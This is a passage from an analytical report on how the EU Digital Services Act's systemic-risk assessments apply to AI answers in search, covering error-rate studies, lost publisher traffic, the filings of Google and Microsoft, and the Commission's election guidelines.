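The first step, rating inherent risk, is harder for AI answers. Much of a language model's caution comes from its training, so there may be no version "without safeguards" to rate. One provider might use the model with its filters switched off as the baseline and another an earlier stage of training, and they would then report different inherent risks for the same product.

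The categories also differ. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta divided the Article 34 list into seven risks and added an eighth for "deceptive and misleading" content.

### Measures that fit AI answers

Article 35(1) gives eleven examples of mitigation measures, lettered (a) to (k). Those most useful for AI answers all have drawbacks.

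| Measure | Closest point in Article 35(1) | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Select sources more strictly | (d) adapting algorithms | A few large outlets get most of the citations |
| Refuse to answer on some topics, or show only links | (a) adapting the service | Users lose correct answers as well as wrong ones |
| Limit when a summary appears, for example by the user's age | (a), and (j) for minors | The provider may need more data about users |
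| Make links more prominent, or move the summary down the page | (a) | Finding a simple fact may take longer |
| Label the text as AI-written and warn about errors | (i) informing users | People get used to warnings |
| Test answers regularly in every language | (d) and (f) internal testing | Tests lag behind the news |
| Correct answers after complaints | (c) content moderation | The same error can return in other words |

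A label on written AI answers has to be based on point (i), because point (k), on marking AI-generated material, covers only images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic.

The drawbacks matter legally because Article 35 requires providers to consider how a measure affects fundamental rights. A toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. Stricter source selection can reduce errors but also harm pluralism. Interface describes a small test by IPPR, a British think tank, which put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, AI Overviews, Gemini and Perplexity in the UK. Each tool relied heavily on one news outlet, and the most cited source accounted for 34% of all journalistic sources. IPPR ran the test only once, but the pattern is a reason for providers to be cautious about using a short list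 of approved publishers to improve accuracy.

### Worked example: wrong answers

When a designated search engine is about to place an AI summary above its results, its first task is to estimate how many people will receive a wrong answer on a subject where errors matter.

ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's list. Suppose 1% of them ask the same election question in a month and 10% of the answers are wrong (both percentages are invented). The feature would then give 1,591,000 answers, and 159,100 people would receive false information. A product of the same quality would give 364,000 wrong answers with Google Search's 364 million users, and 45,000 with 45 million users.

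A 10% error rate could describe two different assistants. One might have a one-in-ten chance of answering any given question wrongly, so about 159,100 people would get a wrong answer to the election question. Another might answer the same 90% of questions correctly every time and the other 10% wrongly every time, so it would give either no wrong answers to the election question or 1,591,000. A provider that tests each question only once can't tell which assistant it has.

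Measured error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

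An answer could count towards the 45% with every fact correct if its attribution was misleading, although people often quote the figure as an error rate. The 20% figure is closer to what a provider would need for the election example. The study also tested assistants rather than summaries above search results, and its raters worked for broadcasters with a stake in how AI companies use news. The EBU and BBC saw improvement since an earlier BBC study but warned that the results were not directly comparable. No repeat seems to have replaced the study yet. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in July. The assistants have changed considerably since then, so a provider should not treat those figures as current.

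A test of AI Overviews themselves gave a lower error rate. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran it for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. The test covered 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

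The procedure was mostly automatic. Oumi's software ran each search, captured the overview and collected the passages it cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check every claim against the cited passages. With Gemini 3, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the sources supported 67% of individual claims.

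Google said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second complaint is partly fair. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate is probably lower for everyday queries, and headlines that multiplied 9% by all of Google's searches went too far. An error on an easy question would still matter if it concerned a polling date. The finding about support is limited because Oumi couldn't see everything that Google fed into Gemini. A claim missing from the cited passages may have come from a source that Google did not show, but a user still couldn't check it against those passages.

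None of these studies compared the summary with what users would have learned without it, as The Decoder points out. Some users would have opened a page that was also wrong. For a provider deciding whether to launch, the most relevant number is the change in false beliefs that the summary causes. The provider could estimate this by having one group of users search with the summary and another without it, then asking both groups the same questions.

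### Worked example: traffic lost by news sites

The effect on news sites falls under media pluralism in Article 34(1)(b), and the evidence on it is better. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in the United States. Participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode for every search.

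In searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, excluding advertisements. People whose overviews the extension had removed clicked 0.61 times, so the overview cut these clicks by 38%. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. In searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved much alike, as expected if the overview caused the difference.

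Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches. If they had no effect on other searches, total clicks to outside sites fell by roughly 15%. This is smaller than the 38% fall per affected search, but it will grow if Google shows overviews more often. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reported that a revision in June 2026 put the fall per affected search at 39.8%.

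Other measurements, with weaker designs, also show fewer clicks when an AI summary appears. The Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. According to Particle News' *Google AI Overviews halve clicks as Google and Pew disagree on impact*, users clicked on a conventional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Pew did not control which searches had a summary, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger one. Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) gives the largest estimate, but it covers only top-ranking pages, and Ahrefs sells marketing tools.

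Google called Pew's sample unrepresentative and said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day. It also says the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested that claim by comparing how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. Google has not published its own traffic data, but Agarwal and Sen said in an interview for Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google "must have" run a similar experiment internally. If it did, the results belong in its risk assessment, because recital 90 expects providers to use the best available information. The Commission can ask for the supporting documents.

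A fall in clicks does not by itself establish a loss of pluralism. The experiment covered all outside websites, so the provider would need separate figures for news, and preferably for different kinds of news outlet. Interface argues that publishers funded by advertising are the most exposed, while subscription papers and public broadcasters are better protected. AGCOM worried that an AI system might leave out small publishers altogether, along with the minority views they carry. A provider that reports only total traffic to publishers would miss this if gains at a few large sites offset closures elsewhere. A local newspaper that closes is unlikely to reopen, which weighs heavily in assessing severity under the reversibility test in recital 79.

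The experiment also helps in choosing measures. Overviews lower down the page had no measurable effect on clicks, so moving the summary below the first results looks promising. It isn't certain to work, because Google decides where each overview goes and may put it lower for searches where people would click through anyway. Google could test this by randomising the position for its users. Adding more links inside the summary looks less useful, since Agarwal and Sen found that cited links produced only about 8% of all clicks.

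Participants who lost their overviews were as satisfied with their searches as the other participants. This weakens the argument that moving or removing summaries would leave users much worse off. But survey answers are a crude measure of satisfaction, and all the participants were US desktop users.

### Objections to the method

The DSA does not specify how much harm makes a risk "systemic". Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, note that the law lists four categories of systemic risk but does not explicitly define the term. Most people would probably call 159,100 wrong answers about an election a systemic risk if they concerned the voting date, but not if they concerned a candidate's age. The law gives a provider factors to weigh but no threshold for separating such cases. This matters most for enforcement, because the Commission would have to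 show that the provider's measures were inadequate for a risk whose acceptable level nobody has set. It matters less for starting an assessment, since the provider has to consider all four categories anyway.

There is no standard metric either. Using Oumi's results for one version of AI Overviews, a critic could correctly report a failure rate of 61%, and Google could correctly report 9%. The risk from disinformation is even harder to measure. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes continuing scientific disagreement about how common disinformation is online and how, if at all, it affects political views. A provider can count false answers fairly well, but it has no accepted way to estimate how much they damage an election.

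Variation between runs is easier to handle. Two identical searches seconds apart can produce different overviews, and Google told AGCOM that answers may change with the time, the context and personalisation. A single screenshot is therefore little evidence of how often an error occurs, but testers can estimate the rate by repeating the search many times. If the true error rate is 10%, a test with 100 runs will usually give a result between 4% and 16%. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

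The number of tests grows quickly because answers also depend on a question's wording. Running 100 questions in the EU's 24 official languages, with five phrasings each and 20 runs per phrasing, produces 240,000 answers. Journalists cannot grade that many, so the provider would need an automated grader and people to check its grades, much as Oumi did on a small scale. This is a burden, but hardly a disproportionate one for a search company that answers far more queries than this every day.

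The most serious objection is that the provider assesses its own risks. It chooses the categories, sets the scales and decides how much credit its safeguards deserve. It also has a commercial interest in launching the feature, and a low residual risk leaves it with less to fix. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, publishes a yearly overview with the Commission, but this doesn't remove the reliance on providers. The first overview drew on data from the platforms and judged their risk management generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The DSA addresses the objection through outside audits and researchers' access to data, so the value of an assessment depends on how well these work.

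There is still a good case for leaving the method open. The legislators finished the DSA before ChatGPT existed, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see its extension to chatbots as confirmation that the law is technologically neutral. A metric written into the law in 2022 would probably have measured the ranking of links and missed invented facts. A fixed test also gives companies a reason to train for it. And an official definition of a wrong answer would give the Commission a say over what counts as true on contested political subjects, which is a worse problem than untidy reports.

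These reasons weigh against prescribing one formula, but they don't justify letting a provider omit how it measured its results. The Commission could let companies choose their methods and still ask them to report the number of questions and runs, the languages tested, the definition of an error, and the results before and after each safeguard. Interface's proposal to track referral rates, the diversity of cited outlets and error rates over time would fit that approach. Article 35(3) already lets the Commission issue guidelines on mitigating specific risks, which it did for elections in 2024.

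## What Google and Microsoft have reported about AI in search

Google and Microsoft have assessed the systemic risks of their search engines every year since August 2023. Tremau's *Digital Services Act Database* explains that the first assessments went to the regulators alone because Article 42 required publication only from the 2024 cycle. Google and some other companies published their 2023 reports anyway.

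Microsoft (2023) announced in August 2023 that it had sent its first Bing assessment to the Commission and to Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator. Microsoft has prepared one every year since, according to its *EU Regulation 2021/784 Terrorist Content Regulation (TCR) Transparency Report*, a web page that also lists the company's DSA documents.

Bing already had an AI chat feature when its first risk assessment was due. Google launched AI Overviews in the EU only in March 2025, so its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) is the first edition since that launch. The report covers the year to 30 June 2025, which includes only the feature's first few months in the EU. Only a few member states had AI Overviews in early 2025, but all except France had it by October, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). If Google keeps the same reporting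 period, its 2026 assessment will be the first to cover a full year of the feature in the EU.

| Assessment | Google Search | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No AI Overviews in the EU yet; low residual risk to media pluralism | AI chat already in Bing |
| 2024 | No AI Overviews in the EU yet; low residual risk to media pluralism | Low residual risk for elections and civic discourse, public health and public security |
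| 2025 | AI Overviews newly launched; low residual risk to media pluralism | The same three ratings, all low |

Google's ratings for the first two years come from its 2025 report, which describes the latest result as consistent with them. The Bing ratings come from a September 2025 report under the EU's code on disinformation, in which Microsoft summarised its second and third DSA assessments. These Bing ratings concern the risks Microsoft considers most relevant to misinformation and disinformation.

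### Google's page on AI Overviews

AI Overviews take up most of one page in the 19-page Search chapter of Google's 2025 report. On that page and in the chapter's list of highlights, AI Mode appears only in the title of a blog post linked in a footnote.

Google describes safeguards at several points in the process:

1. Before the system writes an overview, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the query. They look, for example, for requests for hate speech, sexually explicit or violent material, or content about people who are not public figures.
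2. Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the sources, and the overview must stay close to what those pages contain.
3. The content rules for Search apply, along with some of the stricter rules for features such as featured snippets, the extracts that Google shows above ordinary results. These rules cover, among other things, claims that contradict the consensus on topics of public interest.
4. Users can report a bad overview, and Google uses the reports to act on violations and to train the model.

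Google also says it tested the feature before launch with its search quality rating programmes, side-by-side comparisons and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It adapted some safeguards after the earlier launch in the United States.

Most of these measures are sensible, but the filters in the first step deal with a narrow part of the problem. The categories Google names concern what the user is asking for, and an ordinary question can still get a false answer, as when an overview falsely linked the Munich publisher to subscription scams. Someone asking whether a publisher is reputable isn't looking for hate, sex or violence, or asking about a private individual. Google's list contains only examples, though, so another filter may cover such questions.

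Source selection helps more. Google's ranking systems favour high-quality pages on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, those that can affect people's health, finances or safety. An overview that uses these systems should start from better medical pages than one that retrieves sources indiscriminately. Even with good sources, the model can still omit a warning or combine two correct statements into a false one.

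Google argues that AI Overviews provide "the same information that's always been available on Search", only faster. If that were true, the feature would add little risk beyond that of the pages themselves. But the Munich court found claims in an overview that appeared in none of its sources, so Google's argument does not always hold. A risk assessment should mainly establish how often overviews make such claims.

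Google writes that tight grounding makes hallucinations "very rare", but it gives no rate and does not define a hallucination. Two years earlier, in an April 2023 document on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) defined an ungrounded response as one containing a statement that the input sources do not support. A tester with access to those sources could use this definition to count ungrounded responses and report their share.

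The outside evidence doesn't directly refute Google's claim that hallucinations are "very rare". In Oumi's October 2025 test, 15% of overviews were wrong, but some of those may have repeated an error from a web page, which Google might not call hallucination. Copied errors still harm users who act on them, so Google's claim could be true under its own definition even if many people are misinformed.

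The lack of figures stands out because Google gives many elsewhere in the same chapter. It reports that warnings shown to people who search for child sexual abuse material reduced follow-up searches of that kind by 15%, and that ranking changes reduced exposure to explicit image results by more than 70%. For the filters on Discover, its personalised feed, Google reports precision of 73% to 90% for racy, commercial, violent and profane content, so 10% to 27% of what those filters catch is flagged wrongly.

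Google tells readers which safeguards AI Overviews has, but doesn't give them enough information to judge how well those safeguards work. It publishes no error rate, number of overviews blocked, red-teaming results or breakdown by language, although it evidently can measure a safeguard and publish the result.

### How AI enters the ratings

Google's assessment starts with 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and applies 39 of them to Search. Each one gets an inherent and a residual risk rating. Google rated Search together with the features that appear on it, and the page on AI Overviews gives no separate rating. If the overviews increased a risk while better spam detection reduced it, the combined rating might not change.

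Google weights severity more heavily than probability, so that a rare, catastrophic harm ranks above a frequent, minor one. Its account of this step does not give a formula, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose a frequent, mild error has severity 2 and probability 5, and a rare disaster has severity 5 and probability 1. Multiplying severity by probability gives the error 10 points and the disaster 5. If severity is squared first, the error gets 20 and the disaster 25.

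The weighting is reasonable for a company that also has to deal with terrorism and child abuse, but it puts many faults of AI summaries near the bottom, since most are small and frequent. A wrong polling date should still score highly, because it can affect many voters and nobody can restore a missed vote. Frequent slight distortions in news summaries probably wouldn't, even if together they changed what people believed.

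The report's summary of findings mainly discusses generative AI in two other roles, as an outside threat and as a safeguard. Widely available tools let people produce scams, misleading content and abuse images in large quantities, while Google uses its Gemini models to find harmful content. Google credits improvements in its automated systems, including those that now use Gemini, with "incremental but encouraging" reductions in residual risk. It mentions problematic outputs from its own systems when describing AI-assisted red teaming, for which it develops models that attack those systems.

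This emphasis fits Google's experience. Scammers and spammers have attacked its search results for decades, and it has teams and statistics for dealing with them. The consultations it lists have a similar emphasis. Google says it discussed with outside groups how people might use generative AI to create content that violates the law or its policies.

The leadership teams and "risk owners" of each Google service approved the risk ratings along with central staff. Google's independent compliance function then had to ensure that the risks and measures were properly identified. This arrangement is normal in corporate risk management, but it meant that the people responsible for Search helped approve the rating of a feature that Search had just launched.

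### Publishers and media pluralism

Google rates the residual risk to media pluralism as low, as it did in 2023 and 2024. It argues that Search makes information universally accessible and does not favour publications by ideology. In support it cites studies of ordinary search results:

- The Economist (2019) found no evidence of ideological bias in Google News results and concluded that Google rewards reputable reporting.
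- Researchers at Stanford University collected four million web addresses from results for candidates in the 2018 US elections. They found that Google did not exclude sources from the left or the right.
- The Hamburg University of Applied Sciences compared the top ten results of four search engines for 3,537 queries in 2022, and Google showed the widest range of websites.

These studies of bias and variety in links are relevant, but they all predate AI Overviews, and none measures whether people still visit the sites. A search engine could choose its links fairly and still send each site far fewer readers. Google's passage on media pluralism contains no traffic figures and does not discuss AI Overviews.

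AI Overviews had been available in the United States before the European launch, and Google says it learned from the US launch how to make the feature safer. It could also have examined what happened to publishers' traffic there, although it would be unfair to expect it to have used Agarwal and Sen's experiment on lost clicks, which ran only in early 2026. At the start of the Search chapter, Google counts publishers' ability to "reach interested audiences through search results" among the benefits of Search, so the assessment should consider a feature that may weaken this benefit.

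A low rating could still be right, since Google might have internal data showing that news sites lost few readers or that the losses did not reduce the variety of news available. But the public report includes no such data, so the rating rests on evidence about an older product. Officials were also less certain than Google. EPRS noted in December 2025 that the Commission was assessing the summaries because they could significantly disrupt Google's relationship with the open web.

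### The assessment before launch

In August 2025, the Commission disclosed that Google had submitted an ad hoc risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching the feature in the EU (Ferrari, 2025, *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*). At the time, the Commission was still reviewing the feature as part of its regular DSA compliance checks.

The filing suggests that Google either expected the launch to have a "critical impact", the threshold in Article 34, or filed in case the Commission took that view. In both cases, the filing weakens the worry that a provider would treat an AI summary as a minor change. Google's page on AI Overviews describes the testing before launch but does not mention the filing, so readers can't learn from it which risks Google expected or compare them with what happened.

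Bing's original AI chat predates Microsoft's DSA duties, which began in late August 2023. Microsoft was already describing the safeguards in the new Bing that April.

### Microsoft's filters and what they measure

Designated services must also publish a transparency report twice a year, covering content moderation, government orders and user numbers. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026 covers Bing's AI search feature (Copilot Search) and tools that generate images and videos. It puts Bing's EU users at about 172 million a month, above the 119 million still shown on the Commission's list.

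Microsoft runs classifiers and content filters on ordinary queries and prompts to the AI features. These flag prompts that could unexpectedly expose users to material such as self-harm, violence, hateful content or misleading information. Bing can then withhold the generated answer, change the topic, or send the user to conventional search results. The last option seems the least restrictive, since the user loses the summary but can still look for the information.

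Microsoft checks the filters by tracking "precision, recall, error rate, under blocking and over blocking". Human reviewers oversee these measurements, using Bing's policies as the standard. An invented example shows what the terms usually mean. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts should trigger the filter, and it flags 120 prompts, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is about 67% (80 of 120), its recall is 80% (80 of 100), and its error rate is 6% (60 of 1,000). The under-blocking is the 20 prompts it missed, and the over-blocking is the 40 it flagged wrongly.

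| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that deserved it | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of problem prompts that the filter caught | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Under-blocking | Problem prompts that got through | 20 |
| Over-blocking | Harmless prompts that the filter stopped | 40 |
| Error rate | Share of all prompts that the filter judged wrongly | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |

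Tracking both kinds of mistake is good practice, because a stricter filter usually reduces under-blocking but increases over-blocking. However, Microsoft gives no values for any of the measures, so readers can't tell how it has balanced the two.

The metrics in the table test whether Bing recognises a risky prompt, so even perfect scores would be little evidence that the answers are true. If a user asks when a pharmacy closes, the filter rightly lets the question through, and every metric counts this as a success, even if Copilot Search then gives the wrong time. Measuring accuracy would require a separate test that compares the answers with their sources or with the facts.

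The description has barely changed since Microsoft's report for the second half of 2024, which listed the same metrics, also without values. That report did include some numbers on users of Copilot in Bing, the predecessor of Copilot Search. Between July and September 2024, Microsoft restricted users temporarily in 24 instances and permanently in eight, all involving "jailbreaks", or attempts to get around the safety systems. These figures give some indication of misuse but don't measure how often the assistant misinformed people who used it normally.

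Microsoft stopped restricting individual accounts in this way after it split Copilot from Bing on 1 October 2024. Microsoft's appeal figures in the report for early 2026 cover images and videos, with 1,817 appeals over generated content and two over uploads. The report does not include a count of how often the filters withheld a written answer or redirected a user.

Microsoft explains its thin reporting in a footnote, arguing that Bing's search and AI features generally do not carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it. The definition covers content provided by a service's users, and Microsoft says an AI answer, like an indexed web page, is "not provided by a recipient of the service". It also says Bing doesn't host the content, which conflicts with Lorente and Gardhouse's view that search engines are hosts.

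Article 15 requires providers to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for the automated tools they use in content moderation. Microsoft's 2024 report discussed, under that heading, the software that matches uploaded images against known child abuse material. If the filters on AI prompts are not content moderation, Article 15 does not require Microsoft to publish their error rates, and its description of the filters is voluntary.

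That reading of the definition is plausible. It exposes a gap in the rules for transparency reports, which legislators designed around posts and accounts, but it doesn't reduce Microsoft's duties under Article 34.

In a March 2026 report under the disinformation code, Microsoft declined to give spam figures for Bing, explaining that it can't tell which spam belongs to disinformation campaigns and which to other activity, such as phishing. That is a fair reason to avoid a misleading number, but it wouldn't apply to the precision or recall of a filter that Microsoft already tests.

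### The two companies side by side

The table compares Google's 2025 risk report with Microsoft's transparency reports and its summary of the Bing risk ratings. Transparency reports do not have to analyse systemic risks, so a topic missing from the Bing column may still be covered in Microsoft's risk assessment.

| | Google Search | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| AI search features | AI Overviews; AI Mode in a footnote | Copilot in Bing, later Copilot Search |
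| Filters on queries | Yes, before the system writes an overview | Yes; Bing may withhold the answer or show ordinary results |
| Check against sources | Overviews must stay close to high-quality pages | None described in the transparency reports |
| Accuracy | Hallucinations "very rare", with no figure | Filter metrics named, with no values |
| Residual risk | Low for media pluralism; elevated for several kinds of harmful content | Low for elections and civic discourse, public health and public security |
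| Publishers' traffic | Not covered under media pluralism | Not covered in the transparency reports |
| Assessment before launch | Filed for AI Overviews | AI chat launched before the duty began |

Google reports elevated residual risk for several kinds of harmful content, including some in the public health category. Microsoft rates the public health risk on Bing as low, even though Bing and Google Search index much of the same web.

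Google explains its rating by saying that it deliberately leaves lawful but harmful pages available to people who search for them, because removing them would restrict access to information. Microsoft's rating is specifically for health misinformation. The two companies may therefore have rated different risks, so the labels don't show that Bing is safer. The labels are even less informative about AI answers. Someone who finds a harmful page they were looking for has a different problem from someone who asks an innocent medical question and gets a false reply, but one health rating can cover both.

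### What reviewers found

Part of the difficulty is that every company uses its own method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of content moderation during an election, draws on risk reports released between August 2024 and January 2025 for eight platforms, including Google's YouTube but no search engine. Only Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, used a common approach. The study attributes the differences to a lack of official guidance on method. Google gives the same reason for developing its own method, which borrows from corporate risk management and human rights assessments.

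A second problem is that it is unclear what would count as success. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, a review by the Brussels think tank CERRE, looked at the benchmarks that Google and Meta set for enforcing their terms proportionately and with respect for users' rights. It found that the benchmarks were intentions and definitions, with no specific targets. The review did not examine AI answers, but "very rare" has the same weakness, because no particular number of errors would show that Google had missed its goal.

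Liberties and EPD compared how the first two rounds of public reports covered elections and civic discourse, and found no "substantive evolution" in the second. Their four benchmarks included whether companies treated the design of their services as a source of risk and how broadly they understood civic discourse. The finding covers platforms and search engines as a group, so it doesn't show how Google or Microsoft performed individually, but it is consistent with Google's continued emphasis on bad actors.

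Google's auditor also made recommendations about how the company carries out its risk assessment under Article 34, and Google replied to them in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

The yearly overviews from the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission are more general and cover the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the designated services. The first appeared on 18 November 2025, according to the Polish regulator UKE's notice *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025). *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, an announcement reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, lists the effects of generative AI among the key findings, alongside risks to mental health and minors.

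*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how regulators had spent the previous 12 months going through the first round of risk assessments and audits. Companies began publishing those documents in late 2024, before AI Overviews reached any EU country. The Board could therefore learn from the first round about generative AI on platforms and in Bing, but not about European experience with AI Overviews, the most widely used AI search feature.

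The European Board for Digital Services (2026) issued its second report on 1 July 2026. The report's focus on recurrent risks is useful for problems that many services share, such as illegal goods or addictive design. It is less suited to AI summaries in search, because only three of the 28 designated services are search engines.

### Redactions and access

Each page of the public version of Google's 2025 report is still marked "Confidential and commercially sensitive; prepared for the European Commission", which suggests that Google published something close to the text it gave the regulators. Google reserves the right to remove confidential information, such as details of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit.

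The page on AI Overviews has no marked cuts, but it may still differ from the full text that the European Commission receives. The Commission allows companies to paraphrase confidential passages in the public version where this is absolutely necessary, though they may not declare a whole risk assessment report confidential. "Very rare" could therefore be Google's original wording or a substitute for a number.

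Redactions and publication dates were already causing confusion in the first round of reports. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, counted 19 of 25 services that had published reports in late 2024, in varying formats. Google has since published two reports earlier than the law requires, *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) in January 2025 and its successor that December. Each was described as a voluntary early release.

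Readers also have no official way to check whether a company has altered a report after publishing it. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' online documents, points out that the Commission's transparency page links only to the companies' own websites. The project has started tracking the risk reports itself, and its records could show, for instance, whether a company reworded a claim about its AI answers after a critical study.

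Another route is to ask the Commission for its copy under the EU's rules on public access to documents. The Commission refused one such request, presuming that it could keep the whole risk assessment report confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called this maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually and release as much of it as possible. The recommendation isn't binding, but its reasoning would also support a request for Google's pre-launch assessment of AI Overviews.

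## Election guidelines for generative AI

The European Commission's most detailed advice to search engines about generative AI is on elections. The Commission issued it as guidelines under Article 35(3) in spring 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections that June. *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) covers European and national elections, as well as regional and local votes if a provider identifies a foreseeable harm to them in its risk assessment.

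### The Bing Chat test

Two months before the Commission consulted on its draft election guidelines, the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published *Generative AI and elections* (2023), a large test of Bing Chat. Researchers asked the chatbot about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023.

Academics and local journalists helped write prompts that voters might type. For each prompt, software opened a fresh browser with a Swiss or German internet address and left Bing Chat on its default setting. The team wrote 3,515 prompts but ran only 867 of them, some repeatedly, because Bing's checks against automated access kept interrupting the work. These runs produced 5,759 answers, and 13 people classified 1,374 of them.

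About 30% of the classified answers contained a factual error, 39% were evasive, and the remaining 30% or so were accurate. Bing Chat gave wrong election dates, made up scandals, and named a retired politician as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse. When asked for the latest Bavarian polls, it put the Freie Wähler at 4%, while forecasts that day ranged from 12% to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch.

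In French, Bing Chat evaded 58% of the questions, got 24% wrong and answered 19% accurately. In German, it evaded far fewer, but got 37% wrong and 28% right. Among the questions it did answer, the error rate was almost the same, at about 56% in French and 57% in German. Evading more questions had not made the remaining answers more reliable, which suggests that the safeguards were poor at identifying the questions Bing Chat was likely to get wrong.

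The classification was harsh in counting a correct answer as evasive if it came with a disclaimer that the information might be incomplete. The Commission later recommended a similar warning.

When the researchers shared early results, Microsoft said it had corrected some answers and advised people to choose a stricter setting for sensitive topics, but it left the default setting unchanged. A smaller manual test a month later found little improvement.

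### What force the guidelines have

Article 35 itself is binding, and the guidelines explain how a provider can comply with it. A service that departs from the guidelines must prove that its own measures are "equally effective", according to the Commission's press release, quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

The guidelines are milder than the press release. The European Commission calls their contents "best practices at this moment in time" and says it may amend or withdraw them. A press release probably can't shift the burden of proof in court, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 35 to fine a provider. But a provider that ignored the guidelines and had no evidence for its alternative would be in a weak position, because the DSA already expects it to justify its choice of measures.

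Providers should have their measures running one to six months before an electoral period, depending on the risk, and keep them going for at least a month afterwards.

### Creating content and spreading it

The Commission gives separate recommendations for services that people can use to create misleading AI content and for services that can spread it. It recommends that the first group "have" certain measures and that the second group "consider" others, in both cases as far as technically feasible. A search engine with AI answers belongs to both groups because it creates content when it writes a summary and spreads content when it ranks a page that carries a faked recording of a candidate.

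The table applies the seven recommendations on creating content to one query, "How do I vote by post?"

| Point | Recommendation | Applied to the query |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Make AI content detectable, for example with watermarks or metadata | Difficult for two sentences of text, and more useful for images of politicians |
| (b) | Rely on sources such as electoral authorities and represent them accurately | Take the deadlines from the electoral office's current page |
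| (c) | Warn about errors, suggest authoritative sources, and guard against influential false content | Tell the user to confirm the dates with the electoral office |
| (d) | Test the system on elections before release, using internal and external testers, and release it in stages | Try the question in each language and for citizens living abroad |
| (e) | Set performance metrics, including factual accuracy on electoral questions, and keep monitoring them | Track how often the deadline is right during the campaign |
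| (f) | Use classifiers and filters against prompts that break the service's rules | Answer this question, but refuse to write a fake notice cancelling postal voting |
| (g) | Indicate the concrete sources of text answers where possible | Put a link beside each deadline |

Suppose a region votes on Sunday 10 May, accepts applications for postal ballots until 6 May, and counts only ballots that arrive by 6 p.m. on the Sunday. All these dates are invented. An answer that follows the recommendations might read:

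> For the regional election on 10 May, ask your local electoral office for a postal ballot by 6 May. The office must receive your completed ballot by 6 p.m. on 10 May. This AI-generated answer may contain mistakes, so please check the dates with the electoral office.

Links to the office's own page would follow the first two sentences. The answer names the election so that voters from other regions can see that the dates don't apply to them. It also gives the date by which the office must *receive* the ballot. If a model changed a few words to make this "post your ballot by 10 May", voters who followed the advice would be too late.

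A search assistant might also need to ask about the voter's circumstances. According to a news report carried by Nordot, ChatGPT referred Irish voters to one registration form during the 2024 European election campaign, although the correct form depends on the voter's situation.

A user can check points (b), (c) and (g) by reading the answer and opening its links, but not points (d), (e) and (f), which concern the company's internal work. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a provider follows the guidelines. A bad answer is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because point (b) recommends only "efforts" to use reliable sources.

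The recommendations on spreading AI content mostly suit social networks:

- **Rules:** Adapt and enforce the terms of use so that false AI content about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities, reaches fewer people. Share information about it with fact-checkers.
- **Labels:** Mark deepfakes clearly, test whether users notice the label, and keep it attached when people share the content.
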